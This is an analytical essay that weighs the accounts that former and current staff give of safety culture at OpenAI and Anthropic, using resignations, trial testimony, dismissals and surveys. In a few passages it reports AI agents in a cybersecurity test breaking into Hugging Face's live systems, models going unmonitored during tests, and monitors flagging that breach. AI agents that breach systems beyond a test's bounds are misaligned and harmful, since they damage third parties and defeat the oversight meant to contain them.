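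| Campbell | OpenAI closed two long-term safety teams, and GPT-4 reached India before a safety review | Dates of the closures and the review board's records | Declined to comment on its approach to alignment |
| French-Owen | Staff took safety seriously but focused on practical risks | Staff and budgets for each type of risk | None known |
| Robinson | OpenAI takes too little care between launches | Test and launch dates, incident reports | Said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to |
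| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | OpenAI fired them on a pretext | The file of OpenAI's investigation | Said they broke clear policies on sensitive information |

### The same facts, opposite verdicts

Leike made the best-known criticism when he resigned, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. Lawfare reports that he also said his team was struggling to get computing power, and that OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as both leaders had left.

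The complaint about computing power is easier to check than the claim that safety took a back seat, which nobody can measure. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so its own records would show whether it kept the promise.

A later article in Fortune (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI were still at OpenAI that August. It named eight who had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had joined Anthropic, as Leike had. But Schulman said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He and Leike left within three months of each other and gave opposite accounts of how OpenAI supported this work. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI put Schulman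 in charge of alignment research after Leike resigned, and its leaders may have supported the work more after losing Leike so publicly.

French-Owen, who co-founded the data company Segment, gave the most favourable account of the eight. In his essay "Reflections on OpenAI", published in July 2025, about three weeks after he left, he wrote that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing, and that safety got more attention than people who read the company's critics might think. But he saw more work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with making bioweapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power.

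French-Owen, Leike and Campbell all describe a company whose main concern was not long-term risk, though only Leike and Campbell treat this as a serious failing. French-Owen's account is stronger evidence than a third critic's would be, because he had no quarrel with OpenAI and wasn't trying to prove the point.

In his essay in The Atlantic, Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken but described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, his main objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI has long defended this approach in public, but Robinson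 wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*).

Robinson's examples were already public. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, hundreds of AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident, and it contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Robinson and Altman agree that the safeguards failed badly, but they disagree about whether a company can keep learning from such failures. Robinson thinks labs should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster.

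| What both sides describe | Favourable verdict | Critical verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most safety work concerns practical risks | French-Owen: OpenAI takes safety more seriously than outsiders think | Campbell: it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without long-term work |
| Products launch quickly | French-Owen: admired the small team that built Codex in seven weeks | Robinson: OpenAI takes too little care as it sprints between launches |
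| Safeguards improve after problems appear | OpenAI: it can pause or hold back a model when it needs to | Robinson: the time for trial and error is over |
| Colleagues mean well | French-Owen: the press is too harsh on the company | Robinson: good intentions have not produced enough care |

If French-Owen rated OpenAI's safety culture 4 out of 5 and Robinson rated it 2, the average of 3 would match neither man's view. But they might give almost the same answer if asked how long the safety testers had before a launch.

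French-Owen joined OpenAI in the month Leike left, so they were describing different periods. Robinson worked there throughout French-Owen's year, but he wrote his essay after the Hugging Face incident, while French-Owen wrote his a year before it. Robinson and French-Owen also had different jobs. An engineer building a product deals with the safety staff when they approve it, while the person in charge of safety reports sees what had to be left out of them. Eight people are far too few to separate the effects of period, job and reason for leaving.

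Raters in a panel should also judge independently, and these people did not. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues" and agreed with others who had recently left. He was probably sincere, but he had read or heard their judgments before he gave his own.

### What loyalty and shares do to praise

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, 738 of about 770 employees (96%) signed a letter asking for his return, according to Quartz. Sutskever also signed, even though he had helped to fire Altman as a board member. He later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

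The 2023 letter is poor evidence of what staff thought about safety. Employees had a few days to decide whether to sign, and colleagues could see who had. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of their shares. Some must have admired Altman, and others may have feared the company would collapse.

Former employees no longer have to show loyalty, but some still have reasons to be kind. French-Owen wrote that the quality of the work might draw him back to OpenAI. Someone who may want to return has much the same incentive to be kind as an employee in an exit interview who hopes for a good reference. He probably didn't need the money, since Twilio, a communications company, had bought Segment for $3.2 billion in 2020. His essay also included unflattering details about duplicated code and systems that broke as the company grew. But he could describe messy code without offending anybody who might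 rehire him, while accusing managers of cutting a safety test short would have been much riskier.

Former staff with unsold shares have more reason to worry about losing OpenAI's permission to sell than about lowering the company's value. If someone with $2 million in shares wrote an essay that lowered OpenAI's value by 0.01%, they would lose only $200. If OpenAI goes public, as it plans to, former staff should eventually be able to sell without its permission, and they might then speak more frankly.

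Loyalty can affect critics too. Robinson's praise for his colleagues may be accurate, but he presumably still has friends among them, and a critic who wants people at the lab to listen has good reason to be polite. Researchers can't remove these influences, but they can look for statements that go against them. French-Owen's remark that long-term risks were not the focus is stronger evidence than his general praise, and Robinson's compliments are harder to dismiss than French-Owen's.

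### Rosie Campbell's evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Campbell gave her account in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival lab xAI, had sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of breaking promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The judge told lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). Evidence about safety therefore had to bear on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

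Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. They chose the people most likely to support their case, so the witness list can't serve as a sample of opinion. But the other side could cross-examine her, which isn't possible with a newspaper essay.

According to a Piedmont Exedra report on the day's hearing, Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. In 2024 she belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks. OpenAI closed that team and the superalignment team, which also worked on long-term risks. Members of both teams had a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She testified that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission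 "without that kind of work being done".

According to the newspaper, Campbell learned about both closures at the end of 2024. But OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team in May, and the end of AGI Readiness became public in October. Either Campbell or the reporter conflated the dates. The error hardly affects her main point, and people could spot it only because she had made a concrete claim rather than a general remark that the culture had got worse.

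OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that the closures were a reorganisation and that other teams had taken over the work. That is plausible, and Campbell's evidence can't rule it out because she left. To test it, a researcher would need to know what each team had been doing and who, if anyone, was doing that work a year later.

Campbell's farewell message to her colleagues supports her evidence. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Campbell, who had led a team called Policy Frontiers, posted it when she left. She had been unsettled by some of the changes over the previous year. Futurism quotes her asking colleagues to take seriously the prospect that OpenAI's approach "might not be sufficient" for vastly more powerful systems. She was writing to people she liked, more than a year before she appeared in court, so Musk's lawyers can't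 have shaped what she said.

#### The release in India

Campbell also testified that GPT-4 reached users in India before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviews new models for OpenAI and Microsoft, had reviewed it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the release was one of the events that worried OpenAI's directors before they fired Altman.

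The best evidence about India is Microsoft's own admission, which is stronger than a former OpenAI employee's account because the company had first denied the lapse. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested the model there without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run a small test using an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

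But the admission concerns Microsoft's conduct, and a small test by a partner is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety culture. How OpenAI's managers responded when they found out is more relevant. Natasha McCauley, a director who resigned after Altman's return, testified more generally that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described what seems to be a different episode. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor. But she also testified that Musk had created chaos among OpenAI's executives, so her evidence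 hurt both sides.

Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was needed. This was probably the episode Murati had described. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was assuming the story was true, his opinion is not evidence for it.

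Even if both episodes happened as the witnesses described them, they don't show how often OpenAI skipped reviews. Two lapses would suggest a more common problem if the safety board had reviewed five releases than if it had reviewed 50. The board's records could show how many it reviewed.

#### The comparison with xAI

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need large amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, though she called the comparison speculative. This helped OpenAI because xAI is Musk's company. Musk had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

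Campbell was right to hedge about xAI, because she had never worked there. She could describe OpenAI from experience, but her view of xAI rested on much the same public information available to anyone. The Future of Life Institute's panel had that information too, so its agreement with her would not be independent confirmation.

Campbell thought OpenAI was falling short of its mission, but she conceded that it was probably ahead of at least one competitor. A critic asked to score OpenAI out of five might be judging it against its mission or against its competitors, and the score alone may not show which.

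The trial did not resolve any of this, and no court has found Campbell's account right or wrong. On 18 May the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that the verdict was unanimous but advisory, and that the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims. Bloomberg Law describes the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

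### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang around the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. After the hack, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine its internal records, with Korbak as the technical contact.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, covers both sides of the firings. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing company intellectual property and invited OpenAI to write to him with specific concerns. Korbak wrote that a manager had blamed the way he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said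 she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get IT staff to remove it.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim to have carried out "a thorough investigation". OpenAI told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside group. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

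In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do and let staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, so the two sides disagree about whether the company follows these policies. METR, which could have helped clarify Korbak's work with it, declined to comment on the dismissals.

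On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a judgment by politicians of one party who had not seen OpenAI's evidence.

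The same article reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, to delete messages automatically, a detail neither side had stressed. Someone hiding a leak would want that setting, but so would someone who values privacy. The setting may also have deleted messages that could have cleared the researchers.

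Another claim in the Democrats' letter matters more for judging the culture. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If it happened, this exchange would be a specific event supporting Robinson's complaint, and emails or meeting notes could confirm it.

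OpenAI said on the day of the letter that when it replayed the breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees were right that better monitoring could have helped. But the people who built the monitors already knew what the attack looked like, so the replay probably makes early detection seem easier than it would have been.

### What a grievance discredits

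Someone who has just been fired has an obvious motive to criticise the company. This matters a great deal for claims that rest only on their word, such as why they lost the job. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a person is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. If 95% of people fired on a pretext would say so, and 60% of people fired for a good reason would too, the ratio is about 1.6. An outsider who thought the two explanations equally likely would then raise the chance of a pretext from 50% to only about 61%.

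OpenAI's denial deserves even less weight. A company would almost certainly deny firing someone on a pretext whether or not it had done so, so the denial is almost no evidence either way.

Specific statements are different. Korbak took a risk in saying he received no written reasons for his dismissal, because OpenAI could embarrass him by producing any that existed. OpenAI's silence on the details is harder to interpret, because employers often avoid discussing individual staff in public, partly for fear of lawsuits. Wang's account is also somewhat more credible because she chose to admit that she still had access to the executive's inbox.

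Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. Staff at several labs used the term in an open letter in July, months before she lost her job. Her anger at OpenAI may affect how she describes the company now, but it isn't the source of her view that AI development should slow down.

People who resign over safety also have grievances, but dismissing their complaints for that reason can be circular. Leike was aggrieved because, by his account, OpenAI gave his team too little computing power, so dismissing his complaint because he was aggrieved amounts to dismissing it because he believed it. His later job at Anthropic, a competitor, is a better reason for caution, since it gave him an interest in OpenAI's reputation whether or not his complaint was true.

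Grievance probably distorts these accounts mainly by leading people to leave things out, so interviewers should ask critics for the best example of OpenAI putting safety first and admirers for the worst example of it failing to. If Robinson saw 12 launches, he should be able to give both.

Robinson seems to have had mixed feelings about leaving. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but that its speed made this next to impossible. He had no dismissal to resent, and people trying to justify a decision don't usually express regret about it. But only people still at OpenAI can test his claim that objecting from inside was nearly hopeless.

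### Saunders's warnings about security

In September 2024 Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. When he announced his departure earlier that year, he had answered "no comment" to a question about why he quit. By the time he testified, OpenAI had withdrawn the exit terms that threatened critics' shares, though that may not be why he decided to explain his resignation.

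He also said that, for long periods, vulnerabilities at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not allege that anyone had taken a model. His claim can be partly checked against later events.

In November 2026 a Reuters report in The Indian Express described years of similar warnings. Five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and had told top leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects.

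French-Owen had mentioned the single repository in his 2025 essay, as part of an engineer's description of how the company worked rather than as a warning. Here too, an admirer and the critics agree on a fact. OpenAI does not deny that the repository exists, but says that much of its most sensitive work is kept elsewhere under strict controls. It also says that the repository does not contain its models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Someone would need the weights to steal GPT-4, so the reports support Saunders's general picture of loose access but do not confirm that hundreds of engineers could have taken a model.

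The events that followed differ in how well they match his claim:

| Event | How it bears on Saunders's claim |
|---|---|
| 2023: an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4 | It happened while he worked there, but the hacker was not an employee. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company |
| July 2026: researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the code repository | It shows weak access controls, more than two years after he left and through a different route |
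| October 2026: prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room | It involved an insider, but a hidden microphone does not bypass access controls on a model |

The 2023 hack is the best evidence of the three because it happened in the period Saunders was describing. After the hack, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, shared a memo with some directors, warning that China could infiltrate the company. He wrote it before Saunders testified, so he can't have been trying to support Saunders's testimony.

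The recording device is much weaker evidence, even though it got the most attention. Reuters reported that several former employees were not surprised by it. But people often feel after an event that they saw it coming, and Reuters could hardly have found out how many of them had expected a recording device in the conference room. The engineer was charged, not convicted, and a company with excellent controls on its models could still hire someone who plants a microphone.

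Reuters does not name its five sources, so outsiders can't tell whether Saunders was one of them or had talked to them. If he was, the report would repeat part of his testimony rather than confirm it. Aschenbrenner worked with Saunders on the superalignment team, and people on a small team who share an office may also share a view of the company's security, including any mistakes in that view.

OpenAI's actions are better evidence than its statements. It hired a new security chief in October 2024, the month after Saunders testified, and says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three of the Reuters sources said it had not done so before. In August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security, according to one source. The company is unlikely to have done this if it thought its defences were adequate, though it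 may have been responding to new threats, since AI agents can now search a huge code repository much faster than a human attacker could.

A security failure at OpenAI doesn't show that its culture is worse than other labs'. A jury convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China, and in October a start-up said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems. Saunders had not compared OpenAI with other labs. Checking whether he was right about OpenAI would require the company's access records from 2021 to early 2024, which would show who could reach the weights and for how long. Neither the hacks nor the hidden microphone can replace those records.

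## Do those who stayed agree with those who left?

Former OpenAI employees who criticize the company have often described what their old colleagues think, but few of those colleagues have answered them by name. Anthropic offers a better comparison because when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, people who still worked there said publicly which of his claims they agreed with.

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic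 staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly.

Some headlines made the researcher who quit Anthropic sound harsher about the safety work than he was. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called that work inadequate given the pressure it is under, but not fake. Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* adds that he thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere. He doubted that any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments stepped in or all the companies slowed down together. In his full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he called it arrogant for a private company to take such a gamble at all.

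He had little to gain from saying so. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he explains that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He was also leaving the industry, so he wouldn't be competing with either lab. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. The same is true of Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

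Coxon is a shared rater, meaning he can rate two labs because he has worked at both. If he is a harsh judge, he is probably harsh about both companies, so the difference between his two descriptions is more reliable than either one alone. But he had been at Anthropic for less than a year, and the difference he describes is in how well staff understand the risks. He judged both companies to be failing in how they behave. If a questionnaire asked him for one score per lab, he would have to decide whether staff understanding or company behavior matters more.

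### What his colleagues endorsed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". According to Nolan, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Insider.gr reports that he also said the company was doing its best.

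Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thinks commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors will get ahead stop the companies from slowing down.

Both men agreed that the technology is dangerous, but that is a different claim from Coxon's claim that the companies are behaving badly:

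| Coxon's claim | Subject | Reported response from Hubinger and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Danger | Both agreed |
| The safety work is inadequate | Danger and culture | Both said that no reliable method exists yet, and Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best |
| Anthropic races because it trusts no rival | Culture | Marks gave the same motive for AI companies in general |
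| Neither company is acting responsibly | Culture | Neither man repeated it |

Agreement about the danger is almost no evidence about a lab's safety culture, because people at careful labs, at careless labs and outside the labs can all hold that belief. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a later AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, with 1,489 answers and a median of 10%. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and the questions differed from Hubinger's. Still, his estimate is not far from what researchers in general say, so it can't be used to tell Anthropic apart from any other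 employer.

The fact that Hubinger and Marks could post such things may be slightly better evidence about the culture. Nolan reports that Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so its staff had a strong reason not to alarm investors. Hubinger was still the company's alignment lead in November. But within days of their posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The company may tolerate employees who agree with him but not those who criticise him.

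#### The group chat

A New York Times article carried by The Irish Times quoted messages between Anthropic employees. One wrote of Coxon's comments in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that "it's just public-facing now". Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and thought this was a good thing.

These messages are harder to dismiss than remarks to a reporter, because their writers were talking to colleagues. But Coxon had written about both the danger and the companies' conduct, and it isn't clear from the messages which of the two everybody had been discussing. People also choose to join a group chat about AI safety, and "we've all" may mean only the dozen who post most often.

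Statements made in the days after the resignation show that current staff had been holding back. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". They probably held these opinions before that week. Connor Leahy, who works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long feared seeming too alarmist. Coxon had made the same complaint about his superiors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

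One resignation made it much easier for others to talk about danger, but in the remarks the newspaper quoted, neither Steele nor Kirsch said that their own employer was careless.

### Two other departures from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February 2026 is much harder to interpret. He had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* lists his work on chatbots that flatter their users and on defences against bioterrorism, and calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The letter comes closest to criticism in a passage that PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes at length. Sharma writes there that he has "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the organisation,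 "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in society.

Nearly anyone could agree with Sharma's claim about pressure, including people who think Anthropic is the most careful company in the industry. He named no launch, decision or manager, so a colleague could neither confirm nor deny it. He was well placed to judge, and he planned to study poetry rather than join a competitor, but neither makes up for the missing detail. An interviewer would learn more by asking him for one occasion when people gave in to that pressure than by reading the whole letter.

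In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in late November, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) says he joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before he wrote the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

He argues that good intentions can lead a lab astray. If staff believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they come to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty and can more easily justify weakening safety rules to do so. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually it saw pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He says any decision that risked falling behind seemed to need a very strong justification.

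Zarkesh gives two examples. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement in which it keeps no record of what a customer does with its models. Both changes are public, so outsiders can check them. As an insider, Zarkesh also offers a motive, which he says was competition, though a company can have several motives for one decision.

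Zarkesh also argues, as Coxon and Marks do, that the company has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, since its reason for racing depends on their being worse. His account isn't independent of theirs, because he wrote more than two months later and had spent that time talking to people across the industry. Marks's agreement is the most useful, since he still works at Anthropic and has no resignation to justify.

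Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic does not seem to have answered his letter directly, but two days before he published it, a spokesperson told the news site Axios that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited the delayed training run. Zarkesh and Anthropic agree that the delay was a sacrifice, but disagree about whether it outweighs the rest of the company's conduct. At least some of the sacrifices seem to have come after he left, so he is judging those from outside.

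His account can be tested without relying on anyone's memory, because he predicts that Anthropic will find it hard to support any scheme for slowing AI that would make it lose its competitive position. If Anthropic does support one, he will have been wrong about something important.

thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, judges Anthropic from outside, on the strength of conversations with its staff. The blog post describes a stronger safety culture there than at other labs, especially among technical staff, but also finds that much of the company does not share it. OpenAI's problems, in the blogger's view, run deeper. If Anthropic's culture does vary this much between departments, two employees could give opposite descriptions of it and both be right. That would also make the endorsements from Hubinger and Marks, who both lead safety research, a poor guide to what the sales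 department thinks.

### Who has asked the people who stayed

Several groups have tried to collect the views of current staff. In July 2026 lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about slowing AI development. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with lab insiders and put them on a website called frominside.ai. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on internal debates at the two companies. AIWI's anonymous survey and the Movchan Agency's poll complete the list. The five differ a great deal in whom they reached:

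| Collection | Who is behind it | Number of people | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Lab employees | More than 1,300 | They chose to sign |
| frominside.ai | A nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon | 22 filmed, 12 published at launch | The nonprofit's own contacts |
| Mills | A news site | More than two dozen | A reporter's sources |
| AIWI | A nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections | No results yet | Employees who choose to answer |
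| Movchan Agency | A marketing firm | Unclear | Unclear |

None of them started with a list of employees and picked names at random, as the Soviet Interview Project did with emigrants.

#### The statement that chief executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier* has by far the most signatories. Nolan describes it as a call for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Insider.gr's summary, the signatories wrote that industry, government and society may need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that competition makes it hard for a company to do this alone.

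Amodei signed the statement, as did Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An employee who signs the same text as their boss is not dissenting. A signatory might think their own lab's culture is excellent and its rivals' culture is poor, or the reverse. The statement is good evidence that many people in the labs, at every level, want the option to slow down, but it is not evidence about whether staff trust their own managers.

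#### The filmed interviews

The frominside.ai interviews go into more depth. According to Smartmania, Palisade acknowledges on its website that it recruited people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and that safety staff are over-represented. Palisade also says it essentially agrees with Coxon.

Jeffrey Ladish, an interviewee with an unusually close connection to the project, used to work at Anthropic and says he left because AI development needs real government oversight. *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024) introduces him as the director of Palisade Research. Smartmania counts him as the only person from Anthropic in the series, but Neel Nanda, another interviewee, worked there before he joined Google DeepMind. None of the 12 people in the published interviews still works at Anthropic.

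Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. He also told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much competition forces them to continue, and that they could simply stop.

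Only Irving's remark criticises the companies' conduct, and he no longer works for either of them. Nanda and Phuong talked about the danger and their reasons for staying. The same division appeared after Coxon's resignation. Three people are too few to show whether the division reflects what they believe or what they feel able to say.

#### Anonymous sources

The Axios article is the closest thing to current employees criticising their own managers. Mills cites "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates", who said many employees no longer believe the labs can safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The article also reports that "multiple" employees of frontier labs felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that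 the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Other outlets soon made the evidence sound stronger. Mills had mentioned sources "inside and outside those companies". Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, still relied on the anonymous sources but opened by saying that "rank-and-file employees" were worried, as if the sources represented employees in general. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) described the sources as "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees". Its subheading attributed the complaint about bosses to all 24 of them, but the article itself attributes it to only some.

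When sources say that "many" colleagues share a fear, they are estimating how common it is from the people they talk to, who are probably the people most like them. The New York Times report on the reaction to Coxon has the same weakness, since it draws on a dozen employees at four companies, six of whom said that some staff were urging executives to pause.

#### The two surveys

AIWI's survey is the only one of the five designed for employees of named frontier labs to answer in private. It has a five-minute core and a ten-minute extension, and every question is optional. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published any results. AIWI campaigns for stronger protections for AI workers, and a finding that staff are afraid to speak would help its cause, so readers will need to see the exact questions and the number of replies. The survey invites only current employees, so even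 a good response would not provide comparable answers from those who left.

The Movchan survey found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting. Its other results got less attention. According to Mousicos, 54% said this had happened more than once, nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do, and 72% would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. Movchan, a marketing agency, published the figures on its own blog and benefits from striking percentages whether or not they are accurate. Until readers know how many people answered, these figures deserve no more weight than the 82%.

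The labs' own surveys would be much better evidence, because a company knows exactly whom it employs. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about the effect of AI on work. Landymore repeats answers from that internal survey, obtained by The Telegraph, in which one employee described coming to work each day to "put myself out of a job". No lab appears to have published a survey of its staff about safety, and none seems to have leaked. Boeing's survey of its delegates became public only because an insider gave it to Congress.

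### Why staff hold back

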